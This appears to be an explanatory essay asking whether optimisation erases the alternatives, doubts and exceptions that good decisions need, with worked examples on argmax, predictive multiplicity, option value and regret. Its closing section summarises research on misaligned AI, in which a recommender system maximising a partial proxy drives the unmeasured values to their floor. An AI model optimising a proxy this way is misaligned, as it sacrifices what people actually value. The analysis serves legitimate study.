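# Does optimisation erase the ambiguity and exceptions that good decisions need?

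## The argument and its five claims

Optimisation is a mathematical method of choosing. Someone states a measure, and a computer scores the available options on it and selects the one with the best score. Firms and governments use the method to route vehicles, build investment portfolios and train machine-learning models. Critics argue that it can make decisions worse, because it reduces many possible answers to one and so loses the doubts, exceptions and rival options that a good decision needs. Here, "the argument from lost alternatives" refers to this family of arguments. The critics do not use the name themselves, and some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

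### Three plans for one applicant

In an invented case, a public employment office is helping a 52-year-old man who has lost a warehouse job. Its software has three plans for him: an eight-week forklift course (A), a one-year bookkeeping course (B) and a part-time placement with a charity (C). It estimates that his probability of being in paid work six months after finishing is 0.62 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.41 for C. The caseworker's screen shows only plan A.

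The function that gives each plan its number is the objective. A constraint is a condition that an option must meet before it can compete at all. Here the office spends no more than £3,000 per person, and a nursing diploma dropped out on cost before any scoring took place. If F is the set of options that remain and f(x) is the score of option x, the software computes

x* = argmax f(x), over all x in F

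where argmax is the operation that returns the highest-scoring option and nothing else. The maximum of f is the number 0.62; the argmax is plan A. Scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05 would have put the same line on the screen, so the caseworker cannot tell whether plan A won easily or by two percentage points.

Employment at six months is also a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the office values, presumably a livelihood the man can keep up. Proxy failure occurs when raising a proxy lowers the true value, as it eventually can. Suppose the man has a bad back and cannot work nights because he looks after his mother, and the software has no field for either fact. He is then an exception, a case that the model covers but that the office should decide differently because of a feature the model ignores. The office can act on that feature only if the caseworker has discretion, the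 authority to depart from the recommendation in a particular case.

Critics often add that a system like this erases ambiguity, a word that covers three problems. First, probabilities may be unknown. The figure of 0.62 may rest on the records of eleven men like him, in which case it would be more honest to give a range. Second, the meaning of a criterion may be unclear, as when the rules call for "suitable" work, or when nobody has said whether four hours a week counts as paid work. Third, several answers may be defensible. Two experienced caseworkers with all the facts could disagree, one choosing A and the other B, without either being wrong.

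More data helps with unknown probabilities but does little for the other two. *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, the natural variability of a system, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and lists ambiguity as one source of epistemic uncertainty. It says that people who train models often ignore epistemic uncertainty or assume it away so they can present a single middle-of-the-road model. A wider interval around 0.62 would partly address that criticism, but it would not help the caseworker work out what "suitable" means.

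### From premises to claims

Step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An optimising system scores a set of options and returns the one with the highest score.
2. Its answer contains neither the rejected options nor the reasons for doubting the scores.
3. The objective and the list of options both leave out things that matter to the case.
4. A good decision needs some of what is missing.
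5. So people who act on the answer decide worse than they otherwise would.

Step 1 is close to a definition. Step 4 is the main moral premise, and the word "some" makes it hard to deny but also hard to apply. The conclusion also contains an unstated comparison, since "otherwise" might mean a caseworker with a free afternoon for each applicant, or one with forty files who usually sends everyone on the forklift course. The argument is easier to test as five separate claims.

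Claim 1 is that choosing one option excludes the rest. This is true of every decision, whoever makes it. The man cannot start two full-time courses on the same Monday, and a committee that deliberates for a month still funds one plan. The claim alone is therefore not an objection to optimisation. It becomes an objection when the choice comes too early or nobody can reverse it, but even then an objective can in principle include option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

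According to claim 2, the output hides margins and doubts. The software held the figures 0.60 and 0.41, and the screen left them out. Human officials do much the same when they send a verdict without reasons, although an applicant can at least telephone an official and ask. What is at fault in either case is the report. Two more lines on the screen would restore the margins without any change to the way the software picks its winner. (Doubts that nobody recorded are harder to restore.)

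Claim 3, that the objective omits things of value, also applies to people, who overlook and forget things. But a caseworker may notice the bad back when the man winces in his chair, while an objective with no term for it will omit it for every applicant until somebody adds one.

Claim 4 says that some options cannot be ranked and that nobody can list every exception in advance. Suppose that bookkeeping is neither better nor worse for this man than forklift driving, and that the two are not equally good either (the philosopher Ruth Chang calls one such relation parity). The difficulty of ranking them is then the same for the caseworker as for the software. But a single numerical score always ranks one option above the other or makes them equal, while a caseworker can say that neither is better and ask the man what he wants. Unlisted exceptions are a problem for every written rule, including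 rules that people apply by hand. They count against the software in particular only if someone with discretion would spot the real exceptions without inventing too many false ones.

Claim 5 is that repeated use narrows the options open to a whole population. One man on a forklift course loses little. But if every office in the country runs the same software, there may be too many forklift drivers, the bookkeeping course may close for lack of students, and the next year's data will then include no new bookkeepers on whom to base estimates. This could happen even if each recommendation was sound when it was made. Manuals and professional fashion also narrow human choices, but two caseworkers with the same manual differ in ways that two copies of one program do not. For this reason, some researchers worry about monoculture, the use of the same or similar models by many decision-makers.

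### Where the argument comes from

Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, makes the most general version of the argument. She titles the first part of *Cloud Ethics* (2020) "Condensation", and explains the mechanism most plainly in *Doubtful Algorithms*, the manuscript of an article published in 2019. A neural network passes data, about a traveller for example, through layers of weighted connections. It may have hundreds of millions of weights, and small changes to them would have produced a different result. The network outputs a single risk score between 0 and 1, and officers act on it. Amoore calls the resulting decision "placed beyond doubt".

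Her evidence comes partly from interviews with people who design such models for border control. One of them told her that he "plays with" his networks. He takes the experimental model to the uniformed border team in the next building and tests it against the outputs they have specified. Designers adjust the weights in a hidden layer and watch whether the risk scores move towards the target or away from it. Making the model therefore involves plenty of doubt about the weights, the thresholds and how to divide the errors between false alarms and misses, but the officer who receives the score sees none of that doubt.

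In a public conversation for the UNSW Centre for Ideas, also titled *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore gives the example of police who run facial recognition on a crowd of protesters and get an output of 0.67. She points out that somebody must already have set the threshold at which a face becomes a person of interest. The example is good, but it also shows that the condensation argument needs a qualification. A score of 0.67 is still a measure of doubt, though a crude one. Most of the remaining doubt disappears when the threshold that people have chosen turns 0.67 into "stop him". Systems produce a single number when they answer a yes-or-no question. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories typically produces a thousand numbers, and its designers choose how many to pass on. Condensation therefore supports claim 2 much better than it supports any claim about maximising as such.

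Amoore would probably not accept a fuller screen as a sufficient repair. She argues that the "human in the loop", the person who reviews the output before anyone acts, "can never meaningfully engage" the doubts inside the calculation. She also does not credit people with the clarity that algorithms lack. In her reply to critics in Dwyer and O'Grady's review forum on *Cloud Ethics*, she calls the failure to give full accounts of actions a problem "common to humans and to algorithms". Readers who use her work simply to set human judgement against machines tend to miss this large concession.

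She also writes of a "double political foreclosure". According to *For cloud ethics*, a short commentary on the book, the first foreclosure occurs when many possible combinations of data are condensed into one output, which limits what people can know. The second comes from using that output, which marks out in advance which futures and actions count as appropriate. This is close to claim 5. The commentary's example is a recruiting tool that Amazon began to develop in 2014, which scored applicants by patterns in a decade of earlier résumés. Most of those résumés came from men, the tool marked women down, and Amazon abandoned it. This serious failure came from the data and from what the score rewarded. The full ranked list, with every margin visible, would have contained the same bias, so the case is evidence for claim 3.

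According to its publisher, *The Irrational Decision* (2026), by the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, shows why only humans can resolve fundamentally political or value-based questions. Henry Farrell, who calls Recht "a mate", reviews the book in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* and reports a more measured thesis, that mathematical methods have a "sweet spot". Chip design lies inside it, because engineers simplified the problem into standard cells and then let an algorithm search for good arrangements. Cities and economies lie mostly outside it, since, as Recht puts it, "societies are not computer chips". Recht has written elsewhere that "we can't optimize a trade-off", because when people disagree about the cost function, there is no agreed objective to optimise. Farrell's example is a budget that can pay for either a playground or a fire station.

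Recht's most interesting argument is that if researchers can state the actions, outcomes and metrics of a task clearly enough to test whether people beat machines at it, they have also stated it clearly enough to build a machine that wins. Contests between people and machines therefore mainly involve tasks that favour machines. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is awkward for the critics, because it means nobody can easily check that human judgement does better on the tasks where it is supposed to. The limits of the sweet spot also shift. Farrell concedes that no one can say in advance, except in very general terms, where it ends, and he cites self-driving cars, a problem that proved harder than engineers expected but is being solved anyway.

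Farrell's review also gives a small example of claim 5. Professional poker players began to memorise tables of expected values from solvers (programs that compute near-optimal play) and played that way in big tournaments. He thinks the theory optimised poker players more than it optimised poker.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, are the most exact of the critics. They follow an optimisation through modelling, measurement, computing and application, and identify the decisions somebody had to make at each stage. The modeller first picks a decision variable, the thing to be chosen, which narrows the inquiry to comparing the listed options. A regulatory fine, for instance, becomes one dollar figure, which leaves out the bureaucratic and deliberative process that produces fines. The modeller then picks an objective, which can also leave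 out something important. A shirt company that minimises the cost of textiles may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, and nobody can tell from the model alone whether it ignored those conditions carelessly or deliberately.

It also matters whether a value enters as an objective or as a constraint. A city can let private firms maximise profit subject to a required level of service in low-income neighbourhoods, or it can have a public agency maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include the same two values, but access across the city may differ greatly between them. Solutions tend to only just meet their constraints, so the profit-maximising firm has reason to provide the required minimum and no more.

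Laufer and colleagues illustrate the risk of repeated use with PredPol, a commercial program that used historical crime data to recommend where police should patrol. Simulation studies found that such predictions can reinforce themselves, because they send officers back to neighbourhoods where police observed crime before. Laufer and colleagues warn that a decision that is optimal once may be harmful when an institution repeats it. But they state that they do not think the choices within an optimisation are inevitably problematic. A different modeller, with a different objective or a longer list of options, might have avoided almost every failure they describe. Their paper strongly supports claims 3 and 5, but offers little support for the view that maximising is itself the mistake.

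### Dantzig's complaint

Modern optimisation began partly as a protest against leaving alternatives unconsidered. Phil Tinline tells the story in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*. In the summer of 1947, the mathematician George Dantzig was at the Pentagon, working on Air Force planning problems with a desk calculator. The problems had too many feasible solutions for anyone to calculate which was best. In a recollection published in 1990, Dantzig said that those in charge would wave a hand and announce "I've considered all the alternatives", which he called garbage. He said they actually had experience and "mature judgment", which they used to set rules that limited the options.

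Arithmetic supports his claim. An officer can assign 20 crews to 20 routes in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 ways, or about 2.4 billion billion. Checking them all at one per second would take about 77 billion years.

Dantzig's remedy was linear programming ("programming" then meant logistical planning). The planner describes a plan by a list of quantities, such as tonnes of fuel or hours flown, writes the goal as a weighted sum of those quantities, and writes each limit as an inequality between weighted sums. Geometrically, the limits enclose a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, and every point in it is a feasible plan. If a best plan exists, at least one corner of the solid is a best plan. Dantzig's simplex method starts at a corner, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better score, and stops when no neighbour is better. Because the solid has no dents, that final corner scores at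 least as well as every other point in the solid. In most practical problems, the method visits only a small fraction of the corners, but the plan it finds is still provably a best one.

Part of the critics' charge therefore applies to the officials, who had discarded nearly every alternative without knowing it, whereas the algorithm in effect compared its answer with all of them. Dantzig also complained that nobody could find a direct relationship between the stated goal and the actions meant to achieve it. If the objective is written down, opponents at least have something to dispute.

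The proof establishes that no feasible plan scores higher on the stated objective, so it neither supports nor weakens claim 3. Tinline argues that optimisers dismiss whatever is irrelevant to the objective as an externality. In the less calculable areas of life he prefers a leader's judgement to an algorithm, though he offers no measured comparison of the two. He also grants that constraints are flexible, and that a planner could use them to set strict limits on inequality.

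The employment office does little of what Dantzig recommended. Somebody there cut the list to three plans before the computer began, much as the officials did in 1947. The kind of search he recommended would cover course lengths, start dates, evening classes and paid help for the man's mother, and might find a fourth plan that neither the caseworker nor the software's designers had thought to list.

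## What a single best answer leaves out

### One output for many inputs

A diagnostic program that names only the more probable of two diseases gives the same answer whether their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. If the probabilities are accurate, a doctor who relies on the program will misdiagnose 49% of patients in the first case and 1% in the second, and she cannot tell from the diagnosis which case applies to her patient.

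Argmax, the function that picks the highest-scoring option, is many-to-one, which means that different sets of scores can produce the same answer and nobody can work back from the answer to the scores. Doubling every score, or squaring every positive score, doesn't change the answer, which shows only which score was highest. At the employment office, a recommendation among three plans carries at most about 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3), even if it is based on thousands of records.

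The most obvious omission is the margin between the best plan and the next. If the forklift course is full, the caseworker also needs to know whether bookkeeping or the charity placement came second. A single answer hides ties too. If A and B both score 0.62, both are best, but much software returns whichever option comes first in the list, so what a man does for a year can depend on alphabetical order.

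The reason for doubt is lost when the evidence is reduced to a probability, before the system picks the most probable answer. A probability of 0.51 looks the same whether it rests on ten thousand records or on eleven, although only in the second case is the caseworker likely to gain much by looking for more. Showing the caseworker every score would not restore this information.

### Why a final choice loses nothing

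A decision theorist can reply that none of this affects the quality of the choice if f measures what the office wants, given everything the office knows, and nobody will revisit the decision. Any other procedure, even one that takes the margins and the runner-up into account, must still end with some option x from the same set F. Its score f(x) cannot exceed f(x*), because x* is by definition an option with the highest score.

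When one answer is only slightly more probable than another, many people find it hard to accept always giving the first, and feel that the second deserves some weight. But if the first answer has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3 over a long run of cases, someone who gives the second at random in 30% of cases to reflect the doubt will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Someone who always gives the first answer will be right 70% of the time.

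The reply is sound, and it shows that picking the highest-scoring option does not by itself make a choice worse. But it holds only when the objective is correct and the choice is final, and in offices often neither is true.

A single best answer can leave out information that a later user needs if she weighs errors differently. Suppose a program estimates a 30% chance that a patient has a serious infection and reports only the more likely answer, "no infection". For the doctor, missing an infection is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so she should treat whenever the probability of infection is above 10%. She cannot follow that rule because the program would also report "no infection" for a patient with a 2% chance.

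A similar problem arises with a sequence of decisions. If a caseworker has fifty applicants and time for five long interviews, she should interview the applicants whose best options are close enough that an interview could change the plan. She can't tell which applicants those are from fifty recommendations alone.

Scores also help when a decision is appealed. If a tribunal sees that two plans scored 0.62 and 0.60, it knows that a small correction, say for a driving licence wrongly recorded as valid, could reverse the result. With scores of 0.95 and 0.10, the same correction would almost certainly change nothing. A tribunal that sees only "plan A" has to rerun the whole calculation to find out whether the correction matters.

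### Keeping predictions apart from preferences

The doctor's 10% comes from a standard rule, which the economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses as his starting point. Let q be the probability that action is necessary, c_FP the cost of acting when it is not (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of failing to act when it is (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP and holding back has an expected cost of q × c_FN. The first is no larger than the second whenever

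q ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 1/10. The rule keeps the probability, which is a prediction, separate from the costs, which are preferences, until the last step.

Developers can also account for the relative harm of each error earlier, during training. For example, they can penalise missed infections nine times as heavily as false alarms while they train the model, and then let it answer yes or no at the usual cutoff of one half. Gans shows that the two methods produce the same decisions if learning takes no resources, the relative harm of the errors never changes, and the training weights match it. In practice the decisions can differ, because developers usually add a penalty for complexity, which pulls scores towards the middle, and because changing the weights also changes which distinctions between cases are worth learning.

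His two-group example shows the damage, here with invented numbers. A model trained only to predict sorts people into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. A needless intervention carries a loss of 2 and a missed case a loss of 3, so the threshold for intervening is 0.4. The user acts only on the second group, and the average loss is 0.65 per person. A model trained with those losses built in learns less and produces groups at 0.25 and 0.35. Neither group reaches 0.4, so the user never acts, and the average loss rises to 0.9. Moving the threshold afterwards will not restore the original sorting, because the new groups mix people from the original two.

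Gans proves that, under three conditions, separate training does at least as well for every user who maximises expected utility, however bad each kind of mistake is for that user. The outcome must be yes or no, mixing in the preferences must reduce the reward for learning fine distinctions, and it must be possible to rank the resulting models from more to less informative. He warns that some common ways of scaling the weights break the second condition, so developers have to check it. His theorem also assumes that users can turn a probability into the right action without effort, which matters for any plan to show more numbers on the screen. Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident, well-calibrated predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. For users who find probabilities hard to work with, a model with the cutoff built in may produce better decisions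 even though it contains less information.

### Equally accurate models

An argmax also happens earlier, during training, where the caseworker is even less likely to see it. Training searches a large family of candidate models for the one with the lowest error and keeps only that one. The model that produced the caseworker's scores of 0.62 and 0.60 may have had only slightly lower error than the next-best candidate.

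In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models often fit the same data about equally well but imply that different factors matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Breiman was concerned with using models to explain the world. If ten models fit equally well, nobody should treat the explanation drawn from one of them as the truth.

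Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, shifted the focus from explanations to predictions about people. They consider all models whose error is at most ε above that of the best one, and ask how often these models disagree about an individual. They call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. Someone has to choose ε, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the tolerance as a choice that depends on the application. It defines the set of models around any reference model that performs satisfactorily. Whether models count as "equally good" is therefore partly a judgement about how much accuracy the user can give up.

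Marx and his co-authors give a small example that allows no difference in accuracy between the models compared. A hundred people have two yes-or-no features, which makes four groups of 25. The outcome is positive for people who have exactly one of the features. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, can classify at most three of the four groups correctly. Four classifiers reach this 75% accuracy, and each is wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and every one of the hundred could get the opposite prediction from another equally accurate model.

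Two measures summarise the problem. Ambiguity, in Marx and colleagues' special sense, is the share of people for whom at least one competing model contradicts the chosen one. In the example it is 100%. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer swapped the chosen model for a single competitor, and here it is 50%. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. If the best model's error rate is R and a competitor's is at most R + ε, discrepancy is at most 2R + ε, so more accurate models have less room to disagree.

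Marx and colleagues studied records from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending in the United States. They found that a linear model 1% less accurate than the best one gave over 17% of people a different prediction, and that the choice of model affected predictions for 44%. They conclude that the people affected should have a say in which model an institution picks and be able to contest the result.

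A more recent study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found less disagreement. It analysed records of 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk-assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo built a pool of 78 simple scoring models with nearly equal accuracy and tested them on people released in 2019. Two models chosen at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. The weights the models gave to particular features varied widely, but they misclassified many of the same people, and most disagreements concerned people close to the cutoff.

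Singh and Castillo also derive the lowest average agreement that a set of models with given error rates can have. For a large pool of models that are each wrong about a third of the time, it is about 56%, so the error rates alone did not require the models to agree as much as they did.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures make them look. The 44% from COMPAS counts everyone whom any competing linear model would classify differently, after an exact search. The comparable Catalan figure is about 30%, and it comes from a sample of 78 models that also had to keep error rates similar across groups and to lower the score of an inmate who made progress. Searching more models could raise that figure but not lower it. The 17% from COMPAS is the disagreement with the competing model that differs most, while the Catalan 9% is an average over pairs of models. In both studies,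 the choice of model makes a difference for a large minority of people but not for the majority.

The minority may not be random. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the measures to probability forecasts and found that ambiguity in predictions of rearrest was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. A lender faces a related difficulty when it turns down an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes this with a borrowed phrase, "crisis of justifiability". Accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer its model to the one that would have approved the applicant.

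An institution that keeps the near-optimal set of models can at least identify these people, and it doesn't need to keep the whole set. In experiments with employment data and decision trees, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small but varied set of models could closely reproduce the ambiguity estimates from a set of roughly two million. The institution can then return several answers for a disputed case, refer it to a person, or adopt a rule for resolving doubt.

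Singh and Castillo test a rule of the last kind. It gives each inmate the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They call this a "built-in appeal", since inmates would otherwise have to discover that a more lenient model existed. Compared with single models trained for accuracy alone, the rule raised accuracy on the 2019 releases from 64.6% to 71.2%. It cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as risks from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of error equal weight, rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%, so the rule mostly replaces errors that harm inmates with errors that put the public at risk. Favouring inmates in this way is a preference, though it may well be the right one and the law gives a reason for it. A prison service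 that had kept only the single best model would not have known which cases to apply that preference to.

### When waiting is an option

The losses discussed so far involve information about listed options. A maximiser can also go wrong because the list is missing an option, most often the option to wait.

A company can build a plant now that will either gain 100 or lose 60, with equal chances, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. Not building is worth 0. A program that maximises expected gain and has only these two options will choose to build. But if the company could first pay 5 for a survey that reveals the outcome, it would build only if the result was good, and the expected gain would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 45. The same program will choose to wait for the survey if that is one of its options.

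The two runs use the same objective and the same operation, so the difference of 25 comes entirely from the list of options. The survey costs 5 and saves the company an expected 30, half of the 60 it might otherwise lose. The program doesn't need a built-in preference for caution to choose the survey. Adding an option can never lower the maximum, but someone has to think of the option and estimate what it would reveal.

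An office that always waited would also make predictable mistakes. If there were a 60% chance that a rival would take the site during the survey, waiting would be worth only 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 15, and the program should build at once. It should also build at once if the chance of success were above 11 in 12, because the survey would then cost more than the losses it prevents.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's classic 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considers a natural area that a developer could permanently transform. A planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and then compares the totals will be too ready to develop, because preservation leaves the planner free to act on what people learn later and development does not. Arrow and Fisher argue that the planner should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible step to reflect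 the options it destroys. This correction is part of the calculation, so it supports better optimisation rather than less of it.

Option value also explains Gans's result that more informative predictions are worth having before anyone knows what they will be used for. If q is the probability of success, the company's best expected gain is the larger of 0 and 160q − 60, which is 20 at q = 0.5. If a free survey moved q to 0 or 1 with equal chances, the best expected gain would average 50, although the average probability would still be 0.5. In every such problem, the graph of the best achievable gain against q bends upwards because the decision-maker can switch to a different action when the news changes.

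The companies in these examples know what they want but lack facts. People may also be unsure what they will want. The economist David Kreps studied this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) by considering how people rank menus from which they will choose later. Someone who is sure of her future tastes should value a menu exactly as much as its best item, so a menu of forklift and bookkeeping courses is worth no more to her than the course she prefers. Someone who strictly prefers the two-course menu to either course alone seems to break that rule.

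Kreps imposed two conditions. A menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains, and if adding something to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a longer version of that menu brings none either. Anyone who meets both conditions behaves as if she listed her possible future tastes, found the best item on the menu for each, and added up the results. A maximiser can therefore prefer flexibility. The employment office could build this preference into its software by adding a two-day trial of each course to the three plans and scoring the trial on the choices it would leave the man free to make.

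### Choosing without probabilities

The plant's chances were known to be equal, but the employment office has only eleven records, so it has only ranges. Suppose the ranges for the chance of paid work at six months are as follows.

| Plan | Lowest | Highest | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, forklift course | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| B, bookkeeping course | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C, charity placement | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

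The econometrician Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains how to choose in this position. The office should first remove any dominated option, meaning one for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. This rules out Plan C, because its best case is worse than B's worst case. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The office could choose between them by maximising the expected result if it were willing to assign probabilities to the possibilities within the ranges. If it finds no such probabilities credible, it needs a different criterion.

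Maximin picks the plan with the best worst case, which is B, because its lowest yield is 0.50 and A's is 0.40. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given state of the world is the gap between its yield and that of the best plan in that state. A's largest regret is 0.25, when it yields 0.40 and B would have yielded 0.65. B's largest regret is 0.30, when it yields 0.50 and A would have yielded 0.80. Minimax regret therefore picks A.

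The two criteria give different answers, and Manski accepts that neither answer is "optimal". When several options are undominated, a planner can say only that a choice is reasonable under a stated criterion. The caseworker's screen, by showing a single line, implies a much stronger claim.

If the office is choosing for many similar applicants, it can also divide them between the courses. Manski shows that under minimax regret, the office would split them in proportions that balance the two possible mistakes. With these ranges, six of every eleven applicants would take the forklift course and five bookkeeping, and the largest possible average regret would fall from 0.25 to about 0.14. Under maximin, everyone would still take bookkeeping. Dividing applicants also helps an office worried about repeated use, because next year's records will include people from both courses.

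Manski objects more broadly to accepting one hypothesis when the evidence fits several. One of his examples is climate research, where several dozen groups run their own models and there is no agreed way to tell which is best. Researchers usually combine the results into a single projected path, partly because they believe policymakers want one. Manski and two co-authors instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all of them. This method still covers only the states of the world that somebody has thought to include, and Manski says that decision theory does not deal with the rest.

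Optimisers who distrust their own probabilities can also examine a different number of options. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) models a consumer who must choose one of five insurance plans, only one of which suits her. She starts out giving the plans a 42%, 23%, 16%, 11% and 8% chance of being the right one, and learning more takes attention. If she trusts those figures, her best policy is to consider only the first two plans, and she chooses the first 93.8% of the time.

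Melo then has the consumer guard against errors in her probabilities. She picks the policy that does best under the least favourable probabilities within some distance of her own, and these put extra weight on the plans that her policy would neglect. When she distrusts her own probabilities only mildly, she still considers two plans. As her distrust grows, she considers three, then four, then all five, and the weight on the first plan falls to 43.1%. Melo proves that, in this example, distrust never removes a plan she would otherwise have considered, although it may not add any. The consumer still buys only one plan, and the result is a theorem about a model of attention, with no data on how consumers or deployed software behave. It does show that optimising can make an optimiser consider more alternatives, once its designer has included the uncertainty in the problem. But too much distrust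 is also a problem, because at the extreme the consumer gives each of the five plans a weight of exactly one fifth, regardless of her initial evidence about which one suits her.

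## What happens to values the objective omits

Melo's consumer is unsure of her probabilities but knows what she wants from an insurance plan. The employment office's objective is itself in doubt, because it ignores the man's back, his wages and the care of his mother. These omissions may be harmless, since plans that get people into work may also tend to get them into decent work. Several researchers have tried to establish when such omissions do harm.

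### A machine with part of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes each state of the world as a list of numbers, s = (s_1, …, s_L), one for each feature that a person cares about. Its main example is a website that recommends content, where the features are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's true utility U(s) rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. The cost C(s) also rises with every feature, and because resources are limited, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each feature i also has a lower bound b_i.

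The person can't write down all of her utility function U, so she gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The machine changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route it takes.

On the website, true utility is the sum of the four features, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The best state gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because those are the easiest to measure. Suppose the site starts with 3 for each of them and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18, and that no feature can fall below zero. If the software raises the two measured features together and lowers the other two together, the total first climbs to 20, when all four features equal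 5. A designer who checked then would see an improvement. But the proxy is only 10 and can go higher, so the software keeps raising revenue and engagement until they reach about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are both zero. The total is then 14.1, well below the starting 18. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of the example, true utility also rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever pair of features they put in the proxy.

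Their first theorem is that whenever the process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose diversity were above its lower bound. The machine could reduce diversity by a small amount ε. This would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on diversity, and lower the cost, because cost rises with every feature. The machine could then use the saving to raise revenue by a small amount δ, which would raise the proxy. So the supposed final state did not have the highest possible proxy value.

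The proof assumes that the omitted feature uses resources that a measured feature could use. If diversity used none, or if a varied site brought in more clicks, the machine could maximise clicks without reducing diversity. At the employment office, paid help for the man's mother comes out of the same budget as forklift lessons, so an office that maximised employment alone would tend to cut the help unless he could not finish the course without it.

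### Happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example that a reader can check by hand. Only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True utility is x + y, where y is beauty, and 2^x + 2^y can total at most 20. True utility is highest when 2^x and 2^y are both 10, which gives x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so a planner maximises x alone and lets y fall to zero. At that point 2^y is still 1, which leaves 19 for 2^x. The planner therefore ends at x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, with a true utility of 4.25.

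Whether this does harm depends on where the planner started. True utility rises from 4 to 4.25 if the planner starts at (2, 2), but falls from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at (3, 3). On one possible route from (3, 3), the planner first spends the 4 leftover units of budget, and the damage happens afterwards, when it gives up beauty for more happiness.

| Happiness, x | Beauty, y | True utility, x + y |
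|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step. At x = 4 the planner's gains only equal its losses, and after that it gives up two units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness. Someone who watched only x would see progress slowing and might respond by searching harder.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best possible true utility and what the proxy delivers, about 2.4 here. Actual proxy loss compares the result with the starting point, so it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Finding out what people value takes time and money. In this example it is worth doing only if that time and money are worth less than 2.4 units of utility, so a proxy that misses the best state can still be the sensible choice.

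### When the omission does harm

The first theorem shows where omitted features end up, but not whether that is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every level v, the set of states with U(s) ≥ v and C(s) ≤ 0 must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any one direction must eventually lead to states where either C(s) is above 0 or U(s) is below v. The condition is stated without imposing the lower bounds.

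If Compactness holds, optimising any proxy that omits something will reduce true utility to any given level or below, as long as an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. Without Compactness, this isn't guaranteed. In the example above, moving the lower bound of beauty from 0 to −10 would let the planner gain another 0.07 of happiness, but true utility would fall to about −5.7.

Neth thinks the condition is too weak because the lower bounds may not be low enough for the result to apply. For example, starting from (2, 2), beauty reaches zero before the planner has done any net harm. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the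 planner ends in the same corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

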